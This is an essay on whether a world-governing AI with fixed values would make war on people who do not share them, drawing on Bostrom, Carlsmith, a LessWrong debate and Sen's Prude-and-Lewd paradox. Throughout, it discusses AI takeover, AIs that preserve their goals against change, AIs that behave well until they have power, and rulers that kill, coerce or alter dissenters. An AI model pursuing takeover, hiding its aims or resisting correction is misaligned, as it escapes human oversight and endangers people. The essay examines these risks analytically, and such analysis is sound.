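# Would a world-governing AI with fixed values have to wage war on those who do not share them?

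## What is being asked, and what would count as war?

A world-governing AI is an AI system, or a unified group of AI systems, that has the final say over the world and no rival able to stop it. No such system exists. Philosophers take the possibility seriously because an AI far more capable than any human institution might reach that position, and its aims at that point could shape everything afterwards. Whether an AI with fixed values would make war on people who do not share them depends partly on what those values imply about other people, and partly on whether those who disagree can still fight back. It also depends on what counts as war, which is a narrower category than it may seem.

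### A ruler without rivals

Such a ruler is usually called a "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and who gets which territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one whose abilities far exceed those of any human).

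The definition of a singleton covers much more than a tyrant issuing orders. A singleton can contain many independent agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom allows that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. All of them can solve problems of global coordination, for instance by stopping an arms race that no single country can safely leave.

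None of them leaves any independent society outside its control. When one state goes bad today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene or overtake it, and its reformers can copy more successful societies. None of these correctives is available under a bad singleton. Bostrom adds that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challengers from emerging.

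### Fixed values

People want some things for their own sake and other things as a means. Someone who catches a train to visit a sister wants the visit, so if the train doesn't run, a bus will do. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applies this distinction to artificial agents, calling the two kinds of goals "final" and "instrumental". An AI has fixed values if it does not revise its final goals in response to argument, experience or pressure from others. Its beliefs, plans and policies can still change, and so can the laws it makes. For example, a ruler whose only final goal was that people get what they want would rewrite its laws whenever people's wants changed, without changing its values.

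Bostrom argues that an AI would have reason to preserve its final goals. An agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if its future self wants something else, so it has a reason now to prevent the change. But he allows exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal so that others will trust it in a deal. It might change its goals in response to other agents' preferences about what they should be, or because it has a final wish to become, say, compassionate. It might also drop part of its goals if storing them takes more resources than their likely importance justifies. The exception about trust presupposes partners whose cooperation the agent needs, and a ruler without rivals would have few such partners.

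*God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, disputes that a single ruler with stable values is possible. It argues that minds and states are never fully unified, that any ruler's success changes the world until its original values no longer fit, and that without an external threat its internal factions would turn on one another. If this is right, no AI could govern the world with fixed values for long, though its factions might still go to war with one another.

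An AI is misaligned if its aims conflict with what its developers, or people in general, want. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains how this can happen without anyone intending it. A modern AI system picks up its goals through training instead of having developers write them in. The reward used in training may not match the goal the developers had in mind, or the system may learn a goal that looks right in training but differs from what they intended in new situations.

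Greater intelligence would not automatically fix this. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Even a brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely developers are to build them.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that most final aims make the same intermediate aims useful: staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Power would help the sand-counter count, even though it does not want power for its own sake. How far this reasoning holds in practice is disputed.

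### Indifference, opposition and care

"Misaligned" is too coarse a word here. From a devout person's standpoint, an AI that only wants to count sand and an AI that wants every religion to disappear are both misaligned, but only the second is opposed to that person's faith. Dissenters are people or groups who hold values that the ruling AI does not share. The AI could take any of three attitudes toward other people holding a value it does not share.

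Being indifferent to something means giving it no weight when choosing what to do. A woman who is indifferent to stamps sees no gain when her neighbour's collection grows and no loss when the neighbour sells it.

Opposing something means giving it negative weight, so that its existence counts as a loss. Someone who thinks fox hunting is cruel would rather it did not happen anywhere, even in places they will never visit.

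Care means giving positive weight to other people getting what they want, even when one does not want it oneself. For example, a father who cannot stand drumming buys his daughter a drum kit because she wants one.

Suppose the ruler ranks possible outcomes by the sum V + wS. Here S is how fully the dissenters get what they value, V is how well everything else the ruler wants is going, and w is the weight the ruler places on the dissenters' success. The weight w is zero under indifference, negative under opposition, and positive under care. Care and opposition can be strong or slight, depending on the size of w, but indifference has no degrees.

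The weight describes what the ruler wants for its own sake, and conduct can be a poor guide to it. A shopkeeper with no view about Ramadan may stock up on dates for it because they sell, and a road-builder with nothing against a village may still knock it down to build a road. The shopkeeper appears to care about Ramadan and the road-builder appears to oppose the village, but both could be indifferent and acting only as a means to some other goal.

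Opposing people's values also does not by itself mean opposing the people. Many doctors hate smoking and work hard to keep smokers alive, and a ruler could likewise oppose a practice but care about the people who engage in it.

### War, and violence that is not war

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, has written a paper mainly about what could cause a war between AIs and humans. It defines war broadly, as a violent conflict that is large, goes on for some time and has a goal. The definition is broad mainly because it allows many kinds of combatants. One side could be a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, or a corporation or government made up of different AIs. Neither side has to be a state, and civil wars count as well as wars between countries.

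War does take two sides, though, and each must be able to hurt the other. Goldstein meets this condition by limiting his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power. The idea is much older. In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz compared war to a duel, or to two wrestlers each trying to force the other to submit. He wrote that war is always a collision of two hostile bodies, not a living force acting on a lifeless mass, because a side that merely endures is not making war.

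The Correlates of War project, which catalogues wars since 1816, defines war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War* that the requirement of sustained combat serves partly to exclude massacres. For wars inside a state, the project adds a test of "effective resistance", which Sarkees and Dixon (2020) set out in *Codebook for the Correlates of War (COW) Intra-State Wars Dataset v.5.1*. A conflict passes if both sides had organised for violence beforehand and were ready to resist. Failing that, the weaker side must inflict at least five percent as many deaths as it suffers. So if an unprepared group loses 10,000 people, the project counts the conflict as a war only if the group kills at least 500. Otherwise, the project treats the event as one-sided killing and leaves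 it out.

Counting deaths is a poor way to identify a war involving an AI. The AI may fight with machines and keep spare copies of itself, so it could lose a great deal without any deaths on its side. The idea behind the count still applies if harm is measured instead of deaths, such as the destruction of computing centres the AI depends on or the loss of territory it needs. War, then, is large-scale, sustained violence between sides that can each do the other serious harm.

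Violence outside that definition can be just as lethal. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) reserves the word "war" for conflicts that involve a state and cause at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, and it counts one-sided violence separately. Pettersson's *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (2026) defines one-sided violence as armed force by a government or an organised group against civilians, meaning unarmed people outside any army or militia, that causes at least 25 deaths in a year. It killed about 76,500 people in 2025, out of roughly 244,600 deaths in organised violence of all kinds, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). From 1989 to 2025, one-sided violence killed around 1.3 million people and fighting between states killed about 510,000, according to Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024, last updated in October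 2026).

Well over half of that 1.3 million died in Rwanda in 1994, when government troops and paramilitaries killed Tutsi and moderate Hutu civilians for a hundred days. UCDP's best estimate of the dead is 759,800. Rwanda is an imperfect comparison because a civil war ran alongside the genocide, and the killing ended when the rebel army took the country. A world-governing AI would by definition face no such army. The totals also include killings by rebel groups, so they do not measure what governments alone have done. Still, they show that killing can reach an enormous scale even when none of the victims are armed opponents.

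Killing is also only one of the things a ruler can do to people who cannot resist it. It can:

- tolerate them, and let them live by their own values;
- neglect them, so that they keep whatever its projects happen to leave over;
- tax them, taking some of what they own or produce;
- coerce them, with threats of punishment if they do not act as it wants;
- displace them from land or resources that it wants for something else;
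- alter them, so that they come to hold different values (Bostrom names mind control among the technologies that could keep a singleton stable);
- kill them.

None of this is war when the people affected cannot fight back. The items differ enormously in how bad they are, but one can gradually become another. Neglect kills people if the ruler's projects leave them too little to live on, so a ruler can be deadly without being at war. The Uppsala figures would not include such deaths, because they leave out hunger and disease.

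### Before and after the AI has won

Before an AI could govern the world, it would have to gain power, either with broad support or through a takeover, in which it gains effectively all power without the consent of those who held it. Until a takeover is complete, other people and institutions still have armies, power stations and data centres. These give them leverage, which is the ability to make even a stronger party worse off by withholding what it needs or by harming it, so they can offer terms as well as fight.

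Once the AI has won, its opponents no longer have leverage over it. Goldstein argues that strategic models of conflict do not apply to a human who steps on an ant-hill, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. He therefore leaves such lopsided cases out of his analysis.

Whether the AI has to wage war can depend on whether it has already won power, even if its values stay the same. Before it wins, its conduct depends on both what it wants and what it expects others to do. It may face opponents who are trying to switch it off even if it has no objection to anyone's values, or it may detest their values but be too weak to act on that. After it wins, other people's threats and offers no longer affect its decisions, so what happens to them depends on its aims and any commitments it still keeps.

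The boundary between the periods is less sharp than the word "won" suggests, because a ruler that can't be stopped may still be hurt. A guerrilla movement with no chance of overthrowing the ruler might still destroy things the ruler values, and a long campaign of that kind could count as a war even if nobody doubted how it would end. The change that matters is the AI's opponents losing their leverage, which may happen some time after the last chance to stop the AI.

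## Does a ruler have reason to attack people whose values it does not share?

Once people have no leverage over a ruling AI, anyone whose values it does not share may seem doomed, because the AI can do whatever it likes and has no obvious reason to tolerate things it sees no point in.

The question came up on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, after a user called Sailor Vulcan posted a chapter of a novel in March 2019. In *Why the AI Alignment Problem Might be Unsolvable?* (Sailor Vulcan 2019), characters discover a proof that nobody can build an AI that shares everyone's values. Another user objected in the comments, and the two ended up arguing about what would happen to people whose values the AI did not share.

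### From unshared values to eliminated ones

The proof starts from the claim that people disagree about morality in a way that no amount of discussion will fix. Sailor Vulcan illustrated this with a children's story posted the same day, *A Tale of Four Moralities*, in which someone is stealing teddy bears and four children each stand for a different morality. Ivan (an eye for an eye) wants to steal from the thief in return. Goldie (the golden rule) gives her father a present because he gave her a bear. Minnie (minimising suffering) sets out to return the stolen bears so that nobody has to go without. The thief is Maxie (maximising flourishing), who has been giving the bears to poorer children because he thinks this makes more people happy.

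Sailor Vulcan gave cases in which Minnie's and Maxie's outlooks lead to different choices, though they may sound similar. Someone who cared only about flourishing would accept the endless torture of one person if it gave everyone else a utopia. Someone who cared only about suffering would refuse, and might prefer that the human species end quickly and painlessly.

In the novel, an AI with all four moralities notices that they conflict, makes the resolving of conflicts its one goal, and fills the universe with tiny artificial conflicts to resolve. A commenter pointed out that there are other ways to combine goals. The AI could, for example, choose at random among the actions that all four moralities approve of, and then a single veto would rule out the tiny conflicts. Sailor Vulcan accepted this, but thought the main argument could do without that step. Put together from the chapter and the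 comments, the main argument is roughly this:

1. People's values diverge, and they would still diverge if everyone knew more and thought more clearly.
2. So developers can give an AI only some of those values.
3. An AI has no reason to leave resources to anything it does not value, because it could use them for something it does value.
4. So every value that the developers leave out will disappear from the world.

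The user who objected at length was not sure about premise 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, once proposed building an AI that would act on what people would want if they were better informed, thought more clearly and talked more with one another. This proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", depends on people's values converging under those conditions. The objector thought they probably would not converge, but that this was not obvious. For instance, Ivan might give up on retribution if he learned that it made things worse even for the victims of theft.

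It does not matter who is right about that when many people do not share the ruler's values. If we accept premises 1 and 2, the problems with the argument are all in its last two lines.

The objector saw two things Sailor Vulcan could mean by a value being "eliminated". Either nobody holds the value any more, or people still hold it but the world no longer tends to satisfy it. For example, a world without the love of steam trains might have no train lovers in it, because the ruler has killed them, changed their minds or waited for them to die out. It might also have healthy train lovers but no trains, which a ruler could bring about by destroying the locomotives. Sailor Vulcan never chose between these readings. The second makes the argument more plausible, though the first is more frightening.

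### The fan fiction reply

Sailor Vulcan was worried about minority tastes. The objector had suggested that an AI with values in the normal range of respected human values would be a pretty good outcome. To Sailor Vulcan this sounded like a plan to remove everything outside the range, including harmless pleasures such as adult fan fiction about My Little Pony, a children's cartoon. (Fan fiction is stories that fans write about characters someone else invented.)

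The objector considered a being that takes over the world and, like most humans, places no value on pony stories. If the being cares about people getting what they want, it will probably let people write and read these stories rather than wage "an implacable war" on those who enjoy them.

But the stories are stored on a server, and the ruler could use the server's atoms for something else. The objector agreed that a ruler will reuse those atoms if nothing at all in its values stops it. A fondness for pony stories would stop it, and so would a wish for people to have what they want.

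Fan fiction has no term of its own in the sum V + wS, where S is the dissenters' success, w is the weight the ruler gives it, and V covers everything else the ruler wants. It still affects the total, because its readers want it and losing it would lower S. If scrapping the server would raise V by *g* and lower S by *l*, the ruler leaves the server alone whenever w × *l* is greater than *g*. Premise 3 is therefore false as it stands. Sailor Vulcan assumed that if a ruler has no term for a thing, the thing does not affect any other term. That is true if w is zero and nothing in V depends on the server's survival, and then any gain in V is reason enough to scrap it.

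Even a caring ruler might scrap the server if it wanted something else vastly more and had no other way to get it. The objector admitted this, but thought the world already works that way and people are doing all right. Today a server may end up in a war zone, or its owner may sell out to Facebook, or live in the United States, fall ill and have to sell everything to pay for treatment. In each case the stories are lost if nobody has another copy.

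This comparison makes the ruler look a little better than it should. A fan who sees trouble coming today can copy the files to a server in another country, run by another company under another government. A ruler with no rivals could reach every server. But a ruler that cared even slightly could keep a copy using almost none of its resources, which is more than a bankrupt server owner would do.

Sailor Vulcan also doubted that anyone could build a ruler that mostly leaves people alone. An AI is an optimisation process, meaning that it keeps pushing the world towards its goal. An AI that respected human freedom would have to value doing nothing most of the time, and act only when something was about to go drastically wrong. To Sailor Vulcan, that did not look like optimisation. Another commenter replied with a goal that would produce this behaviour, which gives a score of 1 to every universe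 without atrocities and 0 to every universe with them, and adds a preference for having little impact. The commenter called this goal "horribly gerrymandered", and it is hard to imagine anyone training an AI to have exactly that goal. But it does answer the objection, because an optimiser can do nothing when doing nothing scores highest.

### An admirable person with supreme power

The objector asked Sailor Vulcan to imagine a person with generally admirable values in charge of the world. This person would be made much more intelligent and knowledgeable, and any mental flaw that might lead them to blunder would be repaired. They would also keep acting on their values and not turn selfish, as real people with power too often do. The objector did not expect such a ruler to get rid of people with different values or make everyone live the same way, and doubted that anyone would find doing so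 admirable. Later the objector used Barack Obama as the example, while allowing that someone else could be substituted. The objector thought even an omnipotent Obama would most likely feel no need to take away anybody's fan fiction.

The objector would not altogether trust any human being with the universe, and called rule by someone with decent human values neither a triumph nor an obvious catastrophe. But the objector thought almost any human being would be a big improvement on an AI that turns everything into paperclips, provided they were also able to do the job.

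Obama works as a counterexample. Sailor Vulcan's conclusion was about every ruler that lacks some people's values, so a single ruler who lacks them and leaves those people in peace refutes it. Obama does not share the values of everyone on earth, and that difference alone gives him no reason to attack anybody.

The argument works less well as a forecast, because it mostly assumes the tolerance it predicts. Many people consider tolerance part of what makes a person admirable, so choosing an admirable ruler largely means choosing a tolerant one. If the ruler were instead a sincere inquisitor who wanted to rid the world of heresy for its own sake, extra intelligence and consistency might only make the persecution more thorough.

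Power may also change the person who holds it, a problem the objector set aside by stipulation. One character in Sailor Vulcan's novel predicts that a human turned into a superintelligence, and limited to preventing atrocities, would eventually go mad with boredom and loneliness. An AI with fixed values would at least keep the same final aims.

An AI could still become cruel after taking power, even if its final aims never changed. A politician who was considerate on the way up and cruel at the top may have had the same values all along, and been considerate only while they needed allies. An AI's good behaviour before a takeover would therefore be weak evidence that it cares about anyone. Its developers could not easily check its values either because, as another commenter on Sailor Vulcan's post argued, values are not observable enough for anyone to prove that one agent's match another's.

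Copying the values of one admirable person might be harder than it sounds. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argues that no single brain could hold enough information to settle all the moral dilemmas the future will bring, and that the problem grows exponentially with time. For example, Obama has presumably never worked out how many votes a person should get after making a thousand copies of themselves, so an AI with his values would have to guess what he would say. This is a serious difficulty for a ruler that intends to decide everything, but it matters less for one that mostly lets people do as they like. Such a ruler can leave pony fans alone without having any view about ponies, though it would still need a view about what to do when people's wants conflict.

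An admirable person might refuse to rule if the job came with fixed values. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay on using power to shape the future, argues that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals, and would prefer to leave room for moral growth. Forethought, a research organisation, has also made a case for giving decisions to AIs that update their values through careful philosophical reflection rather than to AIs that lock in some version of today's human values. A kindly ruler from 1700 whose morals never changed might still tolerate slavery today. That is a good reason to fear fixed values even in a well-meaning ruler, but not to expect the ruler to attack abolitionists merely for disagreeing with it.

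### Liking what people like, and caring what they want

The objector relied on a ruler that cares about people getting what they want, but said little about what such caring involves. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this attitude "niceness" and thinks a key feature of it is responding directly to the preferences of the agents one is dealing with. If some aliens do not want to die, that in itself is a reason not to kill them, although other reasons can outweigh it.

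The aliens come from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow-moving aliens. Their society includes practices that Fridman would hate, such as some equivalent of factory farming. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Fridman was too nice to slaughter all the aliens while escaping, and Fridman eventually agreed. Fridman doesn't share the aliens' values, so something else must restrain him.

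Caring about what people want is different from sharing their tastes. Imagine one ruler that loves pony stories and another that finds them tedious but cares about the people who read them. If those readers lose interest in ponies and take up opera, the second ruler has a reason to build opera houses, while the first still has a reason to stock libraries with pony stories that nobody reads.

A ruler that shares people's values may still have reason to kill them. Carlsmith makes this point about utilitarianism, which in its classical form holds that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness. Most people like happiness too, but human bodies are an inefficient way of turning matter into pleasure. A utilitarian with enough power would therefore, at least in theory, have reason to replace everyone with something that produced more pleasure from the same atoms. The same problem arises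 for any ruler whose whole ethics consists of producing as much as possible of something good, such as beauty or fun, because the people who already exist are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce it.

Carlsmith also imagines the reverse, a group with very odd values who harm no one. In a society much like today's, a sect of people who like paperclips appears in the 1960s. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They fill their backyards with neat stacks of boxes, and the richer members own warehouses. Carlsmith does not think a liberal should see this as a problem. (He means liberalism as a political philosophy, in which people with different values live side by side under shared rules.) He compares the sect to Alicia down the street, who listens to noise music, Maria, who collects stamps, and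 Jason, who is a Mormon. A liberal asks whether any of these people is breaking the law or directly hurting someone, and if not, leaves them alone.

The sect then grows, and its members, who are smarter, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else, become more powerful than all other groups combined by entirely legal and consensual means. Carlsmith stipulates that they always respect other people's rights. Everyone else keeps a secure backyard, very large by today's standards, in which to pursue whatever they value, while most of the resources of the future go into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he insists that it is a very different kind of bad outcome from the paperclip makers killing everyone and taking their things.

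The sect can stay out of Alicia's house without caring whether she enjoys her noise music. Carlsmith groups this respect for boundaries with niceness, but an AI could have the first without the second. A ruler might give no weight to what dissenters want and still have, among its final aims, a rule against entering their homes or taking their property. In the sum V + wS, that rule belongs in V, and w could be zero. So care is enough to give a ruler a reason to leave people alone, but a rule like this could also give it one.

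Boundaries are useful because people have opinions about one another's business. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. For example, Jim spends his evenings drunk, watching bad television, and a utilitarian may calculate that Mozart would give him more pleasure. A ruler that judges the whole world by a single standard will object to something in almost every household. Carlsmith replies that his own preferences conflict with other people's all the time, and that a nice person does not take over the neighbours' backyards just because they have become powerful enough to get away with it.

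Pony stories are an easy case, however, because they hurt nobody. Carlsmith rejects the view that everyone's preferences, and nothing else, should count, partly because some people are sadists. People may not torture a child even in the privacy of their own home. In Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide", humans meet a species that eats its own conscious, suffering children. The humans decide to intervene by force because they care about the children, although they also look for ways to preserve the aliens' culture.

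The objector is right that care would keep a ruler from attacking dissenters who leave other people alone, at least when the ruler does not want something else much more. But a ruler that cared about everybody would have a strong reason to use force against slaveholders, and if they could fight back, the result might be a war. Carlsmith raises a less dramatic conflict when he asks whether it would be all right to tax rich paperclip makers to help many poor people who want staples. He does not claim to have a settled answer.

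### Not opposing people is different from protecting them

That a ruler does not share some people's values does not imply that it will attack them. That conclusion needs a further premise. For example, the ruler might want to eliminate those values, or the people who hold them might be in the way of something else it wants, and its aims might give it no reason to spare them.

A ruler's lack of hostility toward people gives it no reason to protect them. An AI that only wants to count grains of sand has nothing against pony stories or their readers, so it would not burn the books out of spite. But it would not save the books from a fire either, and it would see no loss if a sand-counting project happened to start one. How often an indifferent ruler would find people in its way depends on how much it wants their resources.

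The fan fiction reply therefore depends on the ruler caring about others or following some rule that has a similar effect. It is reasonable to hope for this from a human ruler, since most people want at least some others to get what they want, but whether an AI would do either is disputed. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's view that niceness is "very contingent and specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures", and that AIs will not have it by default in any form people would like. Carlsmith accepts that Yudkowsky may be right but leaves the question open, and his essay focuses on what niceness is and what it requires of humans.

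The objector on LessWrong, whose view here is close to Yudkowsky's, thinks a superintelligent AI is more dangerous than a human ruler because maybe nobody can work out how to give it even roughly human values. But that problem has little to do with disagreement among humans, which Sailor Vulcan saw as the source of the danger. If developers could give an AI the values of one decent person, billions of people would disagree with it about something, but most of them could expect to live in peace. If developers cannot give it anything like a person's values, agreement among humans would not help, because an AI that cared only about counting sand would give no weight to what people wanted, even if they all wanted exactly the same thing.

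## Which values would make a ruler hostile to people who disagree?

Some values would set a ruler against dissenters even if it lost nothing by leaving them alone. These values differ in what the ruler would want done, and in whether the dissenters could make peace by obeying. People who can no longer resist have little to offer except obedience, and some rulers would have no use for it.

### Preferences about how other people live

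The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses his example of a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. External preferences can also be moral, as when people want to stop others from using contraception.

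A ruler could have external preferences of its own. Suppose it wants nobody to gamble. It would close the casinos and punish gamblers until people gave up gambling. The gamblers would have lost something they loved, but their obedience would end the ruler's quarrel with them, because its preference is only about what people do.

Obedience does not satisfy a ruler whose preference is about who people are. Dworkin imagined a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences fulfilled just because they are Jews. He would still want this if they obeyed every order, because they would still be Jews.

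External preferences don't have to involve ill will, though. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do. A ruler that favored people who shared its values in this way would still care about dissenters, but would put them second whenever there was not enough for everyone.

### A duty to punish

Almost any ruler might punish people to deter others. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, distinguish this from vengefulness, which means valuing harm to perceived wrongdoers for its own sake. A ruler that punishes only to deter can declare an amnesty once nobody needs deterring, but a vengeful ruler would still want to punish past offences, however old they are and however well the offenders have behaved since.

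Obeying the AI would prevent new offences but would not erase past ones, such as having fought its takeover. If the ruler believed in an eye for an eye, like Ivan in the LessWrong story, someone who had fought it could at least serve a sentence and go home. But a ruler might also treat disagreement itself as the crime. Althaus warns in *David Althaus's Shortform* that fanatics may think it good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", a label that may cover everyone who does not believe in their ideology.

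A ruler might also want to punish people forever. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people. One question was whether we should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed, chose "forever" again when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19–25%. The survey covered at least six countries, with an average of at most about 180 people in each, so the differences between countries may not mean much. Endorsing endless punishment in a survey is also much easier than inflicting it. Still, the wish to punish without limit does not seem to be confined to a small fringe.

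### A wish for uniform belief

A ruler might want everyone to believe what it believes. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* lists typical features of fanatical ideologies, including absolute certainty, refusal to compromise and hostility to dissent. Outward obedience would not satisfy a ruler like this, because people can conform without believing. A superintelligent ruler might be much better than a human inquisitor at telling who is sincere.

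How the ruler would treat unbelievers depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants there to be no unbelievers, killing them works as well as converting them. But a ruler that wants as many believers as possible would lose potential converts by killing people, so it would rather argue with them, control their children's schooling or alter their brains.

A ruler who only wants power is easier to live under than a fanatic. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who would in principle be open to compromise and would have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. Obedience is all a conqueror wants, but a fanatic still has to find out what his subjects think even if they all obey.

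### Spite

Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. They count vengefulness and hostility to a particular group as forms of spite. In the most general form, the weight w in the sum V + wS is negative for everybody.

Nobody could appease a generally spiteful ruler, because it would want to deny people whatever they wanted. If they wanted to obey and be left in peace, the ruler would have a reason not to leave them in peace. If its spite were directed at a group, people could escape it only by leaving the group, which they could do if the group were defined by religion but not if it were defined by ancestry.

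A spiteful ruler might keep its victims alive. If it counts a dead person's welfare as zero and the welfare of a living person whose every wish it thwarts as negative, it has a reason to keep people alive and miserable. An indifferent ruler would have no such reason, so spite could lead to something worse than extinction.

Macé and colleagues think that few humans have a general wish to do great harm to others. But they think the desire to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere, and they note that hostility to outsiders seems to have played a large part in historical genocides. If an AI took on human-like spite, that spite would more likely be one of these narrower kinds.

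### An aim of minimising suffering

A ruler could also want people gone for what it considered their own good. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that understands people's values better than they do. Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, describes it as an AI built to help people with ethical deliberation. The superintelligence concludes that its most important goal must be to minimise suffering. Since no being can suffer from its own non-existence, it infers that non-existence is in the real interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. People in Metzinger's scenario cannot see this because evolution has given them a drive to survive, so the superintelligence decides, out of kindness, to act on its own conclusion.

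Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new beings into existence. A ruler that held only this view could let everyone now alive live out their lives, and obedience would satisfy it, since people would only have to stop having children. But a ruler that wanted as little suffering as possible would also count every future toothache and bereavement, all of which a painless death would prevent. Obedience would not satisfy this ruler, because people who obeyed would still suffer. That is why Sailor Vulcan's suffering minimiser might prefer the human species to end.

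The inference from "the dead cannot suffer" to "death is harmless" holds only if suffering is the only thing that matters. But a woman who wants to see her grandchildren grow up loses something by dying, whether or not it hurts. A ruler that cared about what people wanted would have to count this loss, but one whose fixed aim was to reduce suffering would not, however well anyone argued the point. The danger would come from the term for suffering in V, even if the ruler had nothing against anybody's values and w were zero.

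### When other aims outweigh opposition

A ruler can oppose a value without doing much about it. Suppose persecuting some dissenters would lower S by *l* and V by *c*. If w is negative, the ruler gains by persecuting them only when |w| × *l* is greater than *c*. For example, a ruler that mildly disliked astrology might leave astrologers alone because it disliked imprisoning people more.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a similar point about an AI's wish to keep humans alive. A very weak wish probably would not stop an AI that actively wanted to kill people, but a strong one could if human survival were among the AI's main aims.

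Once the AI has won and no longer needs allies, *c* may fall to almost nothing, unless the AI itself objects to persecution. A dislike too weak to affect its conduct while it was gaining power might then lead it to persecute people.

### The Prude, the Lewd and one copy of a book

Even a ruler that tries to give everyone what they want takes on their conflicts with each other, because people have external preferences too, meaning preferences about what others do or have.

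In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that this causes trouble even in a society of two. He started from a modest idea of liberty, that society should let you have pink walls if you like them, even if most people would rather see them white. He combined this with the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it.

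The two people are the Prude and the Lewd, and they have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The Prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it than think of the Lewd enjoying it. The Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy the Prude's discomfort even more. Their rankings are:

| | The Prude | The Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The Prude reads it |
| Middle | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it |
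| Worst | The Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose the ruler lets each of them decide about their own reading and also accepts the Pareto principle. It then has to rank the outcomes as follows:

1. The Lewd reading the book is better than nobody reading it. Only the Lewd's reading is at stake, and the Lewd wants to read.
2. Nobody reading it is better than the Prude reading it. Only the Prude's reading is at stake, and the Prude does not want to read.
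3. The Prude reading it is better than the Lewd reading it, because both of them prefer that.

The ranking goes round in a circle. Whichever outcome the ruler picks, another one is better.

A ruler that only added up satisfaction would avoid the circle, because it would not care who decided what. It would either get rid of the book or have the Prude read it, depending on whose feelings were stronger. A ruler that always let people decide about their own reading would give the book to the Lewd, though both would be happier if the Prude read it. No ruler could satisfy both completely, since the Prude's favorite outcome is the Lewd's least favorite.

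Philosophers and economists have proposed several solutions. Allan Gibbard argued that people should be free to trade their rights, so the Prude could agree to read the book in return for the Lewd's promise not to. Sen answered that the Lewd might be unable to check that the Prude had read it (a problem that an all-seeing ruler could solve). He added that either might refuse to sign because they believed in minding their own business. Chang sides with Gibbard and replies that someone who refuses for that reason does not prefer the swap after all.

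Robert Nozick put rights first, so a ruler would rank only the options left open after people had exercised those rights. *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (Sugden, 1985) lists several critics, including Sugden and Nozick, who think Sen's theorem misdescribes liberty. These replies may remove the contradiction, but they still leave someone disappointed. The Prude has to tolerate the Lewd reading the book under Nozick's rule, and has to read it under Gibbard's.

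Chang takes up Bernard Williams's example of a majority so prejudiced that it hates even knowing that a small minority is present. If the ruler adds up everyone's satisfaction, removing the minority may come out as the best policy. R. M. Hare defended the utilitarian sum by saying that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang replies that even weaker desires could outweigh it if there were enough Nazis and few enough Jews. A world government would weigh the dislikes of billions of people against the happiness of one small sect.

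Dworkin's remedy was to ignore external preferences. He thought counting them made a person's chances depend on how much others liked that person or their way of life. H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving them out undercounts the people who hold them. Chang thinks Dworkin's charge of "double counting" assumes what it is meant to prove, but agrees that external preferences should not count. Giving them less weight would not be enough, because the preferences of a large enough majority could still outweigh the minority's suffering.

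So a caring ruler would have to refuse some people something they badly wanted. The prejudiced majority would see a ruler that protected the minority as not sharing their values, and the ruler would have to use force if they attacked.

### Changing people instead of the world

The Prude and the Lewd could both be content if they stopped minding what the other one read. The Lewd would take the book and the Prude would do something else. A ruler that wants people satisfied can therefore change their wants instead of changing the world to suit them, and this may be much easier. If S measures only how far people get what they want at the time, a caring ruler has a reason to make everybody easy to please.

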